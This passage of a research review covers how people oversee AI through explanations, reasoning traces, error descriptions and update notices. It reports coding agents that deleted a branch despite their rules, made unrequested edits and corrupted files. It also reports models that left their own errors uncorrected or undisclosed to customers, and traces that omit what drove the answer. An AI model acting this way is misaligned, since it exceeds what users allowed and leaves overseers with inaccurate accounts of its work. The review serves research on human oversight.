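*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar exception. More than 4,000 people without medical training judged whether sentences from radiology reports described something normal or abnormal. On sentences that both the AI and most unaided people got wrong, listing the words behind the AI's answer raised accuracy from 25% to 50%.

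The reason seems to be that the words exposed the mistake. The AI had sometimes based the label "abnormal" on words such as "left" or "canal", which people can doubt without medical training. But the result probably rests on only about 40 sentence-level decisions, each the majority view of at least three people. It also isn't really a newer result, since Genc and colleagues collected the data in 2019.

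The logic experiment by Cohen and colleagues is the main recent exception. People accepted more right answers when they saw ChatGPT's explanations and, on weaker evidence, corrected more wrong ones. Better explanations, or explanations that cover every option, may therefore avoid the trade-off that Bansal and colleagues found, but the experiment doesn't show that the trade-off has gone away. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Kim and colleagues found that language models' explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. They also found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, as did inconsistencies within the explanation, which are another flaw that readers can see for themselves.

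Developers can also try to make people more cautious about a fluent explanation. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two difficult LSAT questions and two photographs of jars full of beans or sweets to count. Participants answered alone and then saw advice from GPT-4o, always with its reasoning. On the LSAT questions, people whose own answer differed from wrong advice resisted it only 44% of the time. Highlighting the words the model was least sure of raised this to 62%, and leaving participants to infer the answer from the reasoning raised it to 63%. But both changes seemed to make people follow good advice less often.

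A one-line reminder to verify the answer did better, raising resistance to bad advice to 56%. Acceptance of good advice was, if anything, slightly higher than without the reminder. Bo and colleagues found no such improvement in the jar estimation task, where a person can't verify an estimate by reading it more carefully. They also warn that people may stop noticing a reminder that appears on every answer. Across all versions of the LSAT advice, participants' confidence rose more when they were wrong to follow or reject the advice than when they were right to.

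## Which layout of a language model's reasoning helps people find the faulty step?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a user can check this *reasoning trace* for the step that went wrong. A trace looks like the marked path through a decision tree, but the highway car's tree was its whole policy, whereas a trace covers only one answer and may leave out things that answer depends on.

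### Does the trace show what produced the answer?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace *faithful* if it reflects the information the model relied on, whether or not the reasoning is valid. A faithful trace can therefore contain a mistake, and a model can write a sound argument for an answer it reached some other way. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a trace can help the model get the right answer without being a valid derivation of it.

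Researchers often test whether a reasoning trace is faithful by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful trace should mention it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention such hints significantly more often than other models. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of the answers it had influenced, while *Lie to Me* (2026) reported 74.8%. The later study used more obvious hints and counted more kinds of statement as an acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in between. Even at the higher rate, about one influenced answer in four came with no mention of the hint.

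Planted hints are artificial, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues looked for odd behaviour on real users' prompts and edited the prompts to find its cause (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). In one prompt, a user asked the model Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names had caused the error. A user would need to know this, and not just that the range was wrong, to guess which other scripts Gemma would misread. Gemma wrote no reasoning trace in this example, but when the researchers studied models that do, they found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even after reading the trace.

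Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step of a trace mattered. They cut the trace off just before a step, had the model finish it 50 times, and then did the same from just after the step. The step's *advantage* is the change in how often the model reaches its original answer:

advantage = P(same answer, continuing from after the step) − P(same answer, continuing from before it)

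In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing. The second led it to a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%. The two remarks look equally important, and language models acting as judges could not reliably pick out the steps that mattered. A judge trained to find these steps did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer, which is the more useful case for finding errors, but poorly on those that ended in a right one. The traces came from small models. Advantage also doesn't measure whether a step is necessary, because a step the model would almost always write scores near zero even if the answer depends on it.

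People also find it hard to tell how the steps in a model's reasoning depend on each other. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 graduates a model's reasoning about simple maths problems and asked which of four earlier sentences a later one depended on. The researchers had determined the right answer by deleting each sentence and checking whether the model then wrote something different. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

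In one question, the later sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not on the earlier sentence that gave the length of the sprints. The original problem also gave the length, so the model could do without that earlier sentence, while deleting the "Hmm" sentence only changed what the model wrote next. The test shows that people misjudge which sentences affect what a model writes next, which is not quite the same as misjudging what its answer depends on.

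More capable models may state reasoning steps that more faithfully reflect how they reach their answers. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) altered individual steps in two models' reasoning to see whether the answer changed as predicted. The more capable model used its stated steps more consistently, while the weaker model's steps stopped affecting its answers as the tasks got harder.

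An unfaithful trace can still help someone check an answer. If a step converts 120 inches to 12 feet, a reader can reject that step whether or not the model relied on it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who saw DeepSeek R1's full trace accepted 76% of its right answers, compared with 61% for people who saw only the answer. The paper concludes that traces persuade people whether the answer is right or wrong, but its figures imply that the two groups accepted wrong answers at nearly the same rate, about 55% with the trace and 53% without it.

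### Six layouts for one problem

Lim, Shin and Hong (*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, 2026) tested whether the layout of a reasoning trace affects how well people find a mistake in it. Fifty people each saw GPT-5's solutions to three problems, in six layouts. On one problem, they looked for errors in the traces, some of which contained one planted error.

The layouts come from different ways of prompting a model. The solutions below show how they differ, using an invented problem: what is the area in square feet of a floor that is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, if each tile is 6 inches square? The solutions wrongly convert 120 inches to 12 feet instead of 10. The last three columns give the real results.

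| Layout | What the reader might see | Faulty step found | False alarms | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Whatever GPT-5 writes when nobody asks for steps | 60.0% (15 of 25) | 12.5% (3 of 24) | 3 |
| Plain steps | "The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet. The length is 120 inches, or 12 feet. The area is 5 × 12 = 60." | 95.5% (21 of 22) | 7.7% (2 of 26) | 11 |
| Self-consistency | Several such solutions, and how many of them agree | 73.2% (30 of 41) | 12.5% (13 of 104) | 0 |
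| Plan-and-Solve | "Plan: find both sides in feet, then multiply", followed by the steps | 57.1% (12 of 21) | 19.2% (5 of 26) | 13 |
| Least-to-Most | "How wide is it? 5 feet. How long is it? 12 feet. So what is its area? 60 square feet." | 90.5% (19 of 21) | 20.8% (5 of 24) | 11 |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general method for area problems, then the same method applied to this floor | 52.2% (12 of 23) | 17.4% (4 of 23) | 7 |

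The third column is the *localisation* rate. Among the faulty traces in which a participant marked a step as wrong, it is the share in which that step contained the planted error. It excludes cases where participants missed the error or said they couldn't tell where it was. The *false-alarm* rate is the share of correct traces in which a participant marked a step as wrong or chose "I cannot determine", so it includes some cases where the participant was only unsure.

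Across all faulty traces, the share in which participants found the faulty step falls to 88% for plain steps (21 of 24), 73% for Least-to-Most (19 of 26) and 50% for Plan-and-Solve (12 of 24). Participants flagged more than 90% of the faulty traces in every layout, so the layouts differed mainly in how often people could locate the fault.

People located errors better in plain steps than in Plan-and-Solve, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (a rough Fisher's exact test gives p = .004). There isn't good evidence that Plan-and-Solve caused more false alarms or that people prefer it, because the gap in false alarms was only three responses and Plan-and-Solve received only two more votes.

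The planted errors may explain part of the difference in how often people found the faulty step. Only six traces in the Plan-and-Solve layout were faulty. Of the 12 people who found the right step in them, none put the error in the same category as the researchers did, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps. Some of the Plan-and-Solve errors may therefore have been ambiguous. A mistake in a plan can also reappear when the model carries out the plan, which gives the reader two plausible steps to choose from.

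Least-to-Most is harder to compare with plain steps because only it and Buffer of Thoughts had errors planted in factual questions as well as in arithmetic and logic. Each layout also came from its own prompt, so the traces differed in wording, length and detail.

Participants rated plain steps the easiest to understand and said they would be most willing to rely on them. But when asked which layout made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, more chose Least-to-Most (13) than plain steps (10). They also disagreed about which step mattered most to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the layout, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

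Lim and colleagues recruited participants through classes at one university, had each person look for errors in only one problem, and used traces written by a single model. Even if a larger study found the same result, it wouldn't contradict the highway experiment, where people predicted better from a tree than from text, because none of the six layouts was a branching tree. A plan or a list of smaller questions still follows a single path from problem to answer and doesn't show what the model would have done if a fact had been different. Participants in this study also had to check an answer the model had already given, rather than make a prediction.

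### Drawing the calculation as a graph

An earlier experiment did include a graph. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 undergraduates check ten solutions to school maths problems. Each student saw one of four layouts: ordinary text, interactive text, code-like lines, or a graph that links quantities by the operations between them. As a graph, the faulty solution to the floor problem might look like this:

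```
10 tiles --(x 6)-->  60 inches --(/ 12)-->  5 feet --\

(x)--> 60 square feet
20 tiles --(x 6)--> 120 inches --(/ 12)--> 12 feet --/
```

The reader can check each arrow separately, and the one from 120 inches to 12 feet is wrong.

| Layout | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
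| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive layouts beat ordinary text on both measures of accuracy, and the differences between the three could be due to chance. So could the differences in time. (The paper gives an identical overall test result for judging solutions, finding the step and time, which is almost certainly a copying error, but separate comparisons with ordinary text support the gains in accuracy.)

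The graph layout's 19-point lead in finding the faulty step comes at least partly from features that every interactive layout had: a summary of the problem, a consistent colour for each quantity and buttons for moving through the solution. Interactive text had these features without the graph and gained 13 points. The remaining 6 points might come from drawing the calculation, but the experiment can't distinguish 6 points from zero.

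Each student judged ten solutions, nine of them faulty. A student who called all ten wrong would have scored 90%, higher than any group did, so finding the faulty step is the better measure. Because each student saw only one correct solution, the experiment provides little evidence about how often students call correct solutions wrong.

The two studies controlled for different things:

| | Lim and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
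|---|---|---|
| Layouts each person saw | All six | One of four |
| Same in every layout | The problem, the model and, before any planted error, a correct answer | The problem, the steps and the planted error |
| Changed along with the layout | Wording, length and detail | Summary, colours and controls |
| Share of faulty solutions | About half | Nine in ten |
| Faulty step found in plain text | 95.5% | 66.1% |

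The last row probably reflects the easier material in the study by Lim and colleagues, where traces averaged fewer than four steps and contained two kinds of error. Traces in the study by Zhou and colleagues had four to seven steps and nine kinds of error. Plain text may be good enough for short solutions but harder to check in longer ones. The type of structure may also matter, because a plan gives the reader more text to check, while colours and arrows make it easier to follow a number through the existing text. Testing a static graph against static text, with the same steps and no other help, would show whether the graph itself is useful.

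### When the agent has already acted

If a model miscalculates the area to be tiled, the user can still catch the error before buying tiles. But an agent that pays bills or edits files acts on its reasoning immediately, so the user has to catch a mistake in the plan or deal with the consequences.

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with a language-model agent that wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, such as a credit card payment, and then carried it out in a simulation. Involving people helped fix flawed plans and errors in execution, but it didn't lead them to trust the agent only when the outcome was right. The researchers suspect that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

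In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) used public reports from users of three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI) to reconstruct 30 incidents in which the agent or its controls did something the user hadn't expected. Users noticed the problem during the action in 9 incidents, after it but before any further effects in 5, and only after damage had occurred in 16. No report described anyone noticing before the action began, largely because a user who stops an agent in time seldom has an incident to report.

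In 17 incidents, users relied on a control that existed, but they couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. For example, one Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one tool, but the agent edited files with shell commands. It corrupted a file, and by the time the user noticed, days later, the damage had reached the backups. A clearer reasoning trace would hardly have helped, because the agent had never received the rules and so had no reason to mention them. The user had misunderstood the software around the language model, which a reasoning trace doesn't describe.

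Only three incidents involved a control that failed even though the user had understood it correctly. In one, Gemini CLI listed 14 active rules against dangerous commands, including deleting a branch (a separate line of work on the code), and then deleted a branch twice.

When users intervened, they contained the problem fully in 6 incidents and partly in 8. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing, but then ran a command to undo its changes without checking for unsaved work. In other cases, people couldn't tell which version of their work was the real one. After two restarts, a Codex user found the latest conversation gone and an old checkpoint back with a "Continue" button. The user didn't press it because doing so might have repeated steps that had already taken effect.

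In some reports, users later tended to stop trusting the agent to follow a rule and switched to safeguards they could inspect, such as a check that runs before every edit. These users had revised their understanding of the agent, though most reports end too soon to show whether the change lasted. Yan chose well-documented incidents and classified them without a second rater, so the counts don't show how common each kind of failure is.

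### Errors the user never hears about

The coding-agent users at least found out that something had gone wrong, but an agent's mistake often looks like a success. For example, if an agent switches on roaming for the wrong phone line, the phone company's software still returns a success message.

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks. They restored the situation just after each error and had 12 models continue from there, usually after a mistake that another model had made. Depending on the run, the models got no help or were told that there had been an error, where it was, or how to repair it.

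The phone and banking tasks included a simulated customer. Without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol told the customer about the error in 74% of its runs. None of the other 11 models did so in more than 6%, even when they had the error's location. With a repair plan, six models told the customer in more than 60% of their runs, but the plan included reminders of when to involve the customer, so this doesn't show that they would have disclosed the error unprompted.

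With a plan, gpt-oss-20b told the customer about the error in 61% of these runs but corrected it in none. Across all its tasks, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, completed 16% of recoveries without help and 27% with a plan. A recovery counted as complete only if the model corrected the error, finished the task and, where there was a customer, disclosed the error. Some errors were impossible to fix, which lowers these rates. Ten of the 12 models were open-weight and the other two came from OpenAI, so other companies' leading models might behave differently.

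In a third set of tasks, involving personal apps, Dokme and colleagues found 84 runs that passed the task's success test. The original error remained in 40 of them, and in some of those the user had paid for something twice. Someone who sees that the task is finished has little reason to open the trace, whatever its layout.

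## Can people be taught where an AI fails, and does the lesson survive an update?

A user who can't read every reasoning trace has to decide which of an AI's answers to check, even if each answer comes with an explanation. She could learn in advance which kinds of cases the AI tends to get wrong (its error boundary), without first understanding how it decides.

### Describing the AI's weak spots

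Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, call this kind of information a *behaviour description*. For example, a developer might tell users that a spam filter wrongly flags marketing emails 53% of the time. The description states a pattern in the AI's output but not the reason for it.

Their 225 online participants spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, a third of the participants worked alone, a third saw a simulated AI's answers, and a third also saw behaviour descriptions. Everyone labelled 30 items:

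| Items | Example from the review task | AI's correct answers | Description shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary items | Most reviews | 19 of 20 | No |
| 5 from a weak group | Reviews under 50 words | 2 of 5 | Yes |
| 5 from a weaker group | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks | 1 of 5 | Yes |

On the review and bird tasks, people who had both the AI's answers and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. But they weren't significantly more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers, so these results don't show that the descriptions helped. On the satellite image task, people were already about 90% accurate without the AI, which left little room for improvement.

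The descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six weak groups, which contained two similar species of woodpecker. People could tell the woodpeckers apart when they worked alone. They did worse when they saw only the AI's answers, but adding the descriptions reversed that decline.

In the review task, the descriptions made no significant difference in either weak group. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. But a review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and reversed it on the weak groups would have got 26 of 30 right, compared with 22 for copying it every time. Participants averaged fewer than 22. They might have done better if the descriptions had told them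 that the opposite answer was usually right.

Cabrera and colleagues found a more consistent effect on the ordinary items, where people seemed to rely on the AI more once they knew where its errors were concentrated. Ben reasoned this way when he kept trusting the AI on typed invoices. This evidence is also only suggestive, because they reported no significant difference in accuracy on these items between people who had the descriptions and people who had only the AI's answers.

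### A tree trained on the AI's mistakes

Someone has to find the weak groups before anyone can describe them. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, used a decision tree to do this:

1. They trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) to predict whether a person in California earned more than $80,000. It was right about 80% of the people it hadn't seen in training.
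2. They ran the forest on its own training data and replaced each person's income label with a note of whether the forest had been right or wrong.
3. The forest was right about 90% of these people, so a new tree could have scored 90% by always answering "right". To prevent this, they balanced the data so that half the examples were mistakes.
4. They trained a decision tree to predict the new label from the same facts, such as age, education and working hours.
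5. For the people at each leaf, they calculated how often the forest was right.

The result is a tree of errors, which differs from a tree of the agent's policy. The invented highway car's policy tree ends in actions such as "hold speed". A tree of its errors, with invented percentages, might look like this:

```
Is the gap under 30 m, with both lanes blocked?
|-- no  --> car is right 99% of the time
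|-- yes
    Is the car closing on the vehicle ahead?
    |-- no  --> car is right 97% of the time
    |-- yes --> car is right 10% of the time
```

The second test uses closing speed, which the car doesn't use. A policy tree can't contain that test, even though the test separates the dangerous cases from the harmless ones. But the error tree doesn't show what the car will do or which rule needs fixing.

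Behzad and colleagues trained a much larger tree, with 517 nodes, 259 of them leaves. It predicted whether the forest was right with 66% accuracy, compared with the 50% that guessing would give on balanced data. They also trained it on mistakes the forest made about people in its own training data, which may differ from its mistakes about new people.

Behzad and colleagues didn't show participants this tree because they thought even a single path through it might be overwhelming. Participants saw only a number from the relevant leaf, such as "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%". The experiment therefore tests the effect of showing a number derived from a tree, and participants didn't learn what made the individuals similar.

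The 272 participants each judged 40 people's incomes and learned after every judgement whether they were right:

| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Answer and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Answer and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Answer, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar individuals | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without the AI. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 80%, and the best group got only about one more judgement right than that.

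The AI was wrong about 8 of the 40 people. The researchers chose four mistakes for which the AI's accuracy for similar individuals was below 80%, a useful warning, and four for which it was above 80% and therefore misleading. Compared with seeing only the AI's answer, also seeing this accuracy figure cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by about 45% when the figure was a warning and raised them by about 88% when it was misleading. Across all eight mistakes, the odds did not change significantly, but people accepted more of the AI's right answers when they saw the figure.

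Behzad and colleagues suggest that this number calibrated trust slightly better than the confidence score did, but the difference between the two groups wasn't significant. Ratings of how well people understood the AI didn't differ significantly between the groups either.

### Lessons before the task

In both experiments, the screen showed the relevant information beside each case. A lesson given beforehand is harder to use, because people have to remember the pattern and recognise when it applies.

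*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes software that writes such lessons. The software looks for groups of cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model describes each group. The software then searches for counterexamples to each description and has the model revise it. In one example, the model's first description of a set of photographs mentioned highways at night. After the software gave it a photograph of a busy city street at night, the model added that the roads were empty.

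The main task was to spot traffic lights in blurred photographs. In each lesson, participants judged a photograph, learned whether their own answer and the AI's were right, and then read a description of the photograph's group and advice on whether to use the AI for that group. They later repeated any lessons they had got wrong.

People who took these lessons were 82.6% accurate with the AI, compared with 77.2% for people who didn't. A third group practised on photographs chosen by another method, with feedback but no descriptions or advice, and reached 80.4%. The 2.2-point gap between the two kinds of training has a standard error of about 1.9, so practice with feedback may account for much of the gain.

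The lessons had no effect when people answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects with help from GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model. Accuracy was 74.4% with the lessons and 75.0% without them. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) investigated three possible reasons: there were no patterns worth teaching, the software missed them, or the test measured the wrong thing.

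To decide whether a group of questions is worth teaching, they use two measures:

coverage = errors in the group / all the AI's errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct answers in the group

Suppose an AI makes 100 errors on a maths test, including 30 on fractions, and gets 60 other fraction problems right. The fractions group has a coverage of 30% (its share of all the errors) and an error ratio of 0.5 (30 wrong to 60 right), which means the AI gets one fraction problem in three wrong. Stringham and colleagues treated groups with a ratio of at least 0.5 as worth teaching.

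On a set of 4,900 school maths problems, GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which covered 38% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o, from 2024, had only one, which covered 11%. A GPT-4o user would have less to learn, but the lesson would not prepare her for the other 89% of errors. The researchers grouped problems only by the test's own skill categories, so they may have missed other patterns.

The software was a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues had another language model rate how well the generated descriptions matched the known patterns, on a scale of 1 to 5. The method from Mozannar and colleagues never averaged more than 3.25, and descriptions rated 3 often left out something important. Showing a language model the errors and asking what they had in common usually worked better.

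The test may also have missed some learning. A person can correctly suspect that the AI is wrong about a question and still not know the answer. People working alone answered only 53% of these questions correctly. So Stringham and colleagues gave 20 people the original lessons but asked them only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating when the AI would fail.

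This is direct evidence that people revised their understanding of the AI, though the study was small. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, who answered the same 20 questions before and after the lessons. No comparison group answered the questions twice without the lessons, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

The results also varied greatly by subject:

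| Subject | Correct before the lessons | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |

Where people got worse, they seem to have applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. Software could prevent this by matching each question to the right description, as the screen did for Cabrera and colleagues' participants. But when Mozannar and colleagues taught their advice and also displayed it beside each case, accuracy on the traffic-light task was 79.9%, no higher than with the lessons alone.

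### When an update moves the errors

Developers usually prefer to fix a weakness rather than teach people about it. But Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners described fixing one problem only to see the model start failing somewhere else. An update can therefore make an AI more accurate but worse to work with for people who learned its old weaknesses.

Suppose a worker in the assembly-line game knows that Marvin fails on all small circles, which make up 20 of every 100 objects. She presses "compute" for those, which earns nothing, and accepts Marvin's answer for the other 80. She gains 4 cents when an answer she accepts is right and loses 16 cents when it is wrong. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

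| | Marvin's errors per 100 objects | Her earnings if she carries on as before | Her earnings once she learns the new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 20 small circles | 320 cents | 320 cents |
| Compatible update | 15 of the small circles | 320 cents | 340 cents |
| Incompatible update | 15 large squares | 20 cents | 340 cents |

After the incompatible update, she accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so she earns 260 cents and loses 240, for a net of 20 cents. A worker who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would have gone from earning nothing to earning 100 cents. The update lowers her earnings because she had learned where Marvin used to fail.

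Bansal and colleagues borrow the term *backward compatibility* from software engineering, where it means that an updated system still works with older programs. They measure it with a compatibility score:

C = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The compatible update in the table scores 80/80, or 100%, and the incompatible one scores 65/80, or 81%.

In a test with the real game, an update raised the accuracy of the AI, Marvin, from 80% to 85% halfway through 150 objects. Workers did better after a compatible update than with no update, but worse after an incompatible one, because they had to learn again where Marvin failed.

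Ordinary retraining doesn't ensure compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. The new models performed better overall but got only 40% to 76% of the old models' correct cases right. Developers can improve this by adding a penalty during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases the old version got right

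A larger λ increases the penalty for new errors. Up to a point, this improved compatibility with little loss of performance, but high compatibility could make the new model noticeably less accurate.

An updated language model can also get questions wrong that the old version got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, August 2026) examines these errors, called *negative flips*. For example, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. The negative flip rate is 1 − C, where C is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right.

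The study's five main updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on one set of coding problems, every updated version failed at least 8% of the problems the old version had solved (calculated from the published ranges). On multiple-choice questions, the new errors tended to occur where the old version had low confidence. This was much less true of code, so a programmer can't assume that new errors will fall on problems that were already difficult for the AI. The models were small open-weight ones released between 2023 and 2025, and the rates may differ for current leading models.

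An update can also change an AI's judgement where there is no single right answer. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that all five version changes it examined altered how harshly language models graded essays. Even within one model family, some changes made grading harsher and others made it more lenient, so a teacher who had learned to correct for a harsh grader could make the next version's marks less accurate by applying the same correction.

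### Would the user notice?

Users sometimes see little sign that a chatbot's behavior has changed. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked chatbots' ratings daily. After Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface in September 2026, its chatbot's average rating of presidential actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence from 4.05 to 2.92. The main visible sign was a renamed option. Mistral didn't identify the model behind the new interface, so the cause could have been a new model or something else in the software.

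People seem to explore again when they know they have a new model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that users who switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began varying their prompts about as much as new users do. The study's chat logs record how people worded their requests, but not whether they revised their beliefs about where the AI fails.

When an update changes an AI's explanations, the new explanations might alert people to the change. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) tested this with an AI that predicted whether mushrooms were poisonous and highlighted the two features that mattered most to each prediction. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers told participants that the AI was being updated. For the next 15, all participants saw the same predictions, but the highlighted features were either the same as the old version would have chosen, partly different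 or almost entirely different.

The 361 participants could perceive the changes to some extent, but the changes had no reliable effect on how often they followed the AI or how much they trusted it. Among the 98 who had best understood the old version, those who perceived a larger change tended to think the AI had become more accurate, even though its predictions were identical in all three groups and nobody received feedback on them. Similarly, in the experiment by Pareek and colleagues, announcing an update was enough to raise trust.

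Wang and Yin then repeated the experiment with loans, a subject on which people have stronger opinions. Some explanations changed from citing features that seemed irrelevant, such as the month of the loan, to citing sensible ones, such as the applicant's income, while others changed in the opposite direction. Trust and satisfaction ratings rose or fell according to how well the new explanations matched what people already believed, but how often people followed the AI again showed no reliable change. An update can therefore seem better or worse to users even when the AI's predictions haven't changed.

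In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people used a language model that the researchers had described accurately, oversold or undersold. The description changed how participants used the model and what they thought of it, but not how well they did the task.

Cabrera and colleagues propose giving users new behaviour descriptions with each update. In the assembly-line example, a note that Marvin now handles small circles but fails on large squares could immediately raise the worker's earnings from 20 to 340 cents. None of these experiments tested such a note. Bansal and colleagues' workers had to discover the new errors by losing money, and Wang and Yin tested people's knowledge of the AI's rules only before the update.
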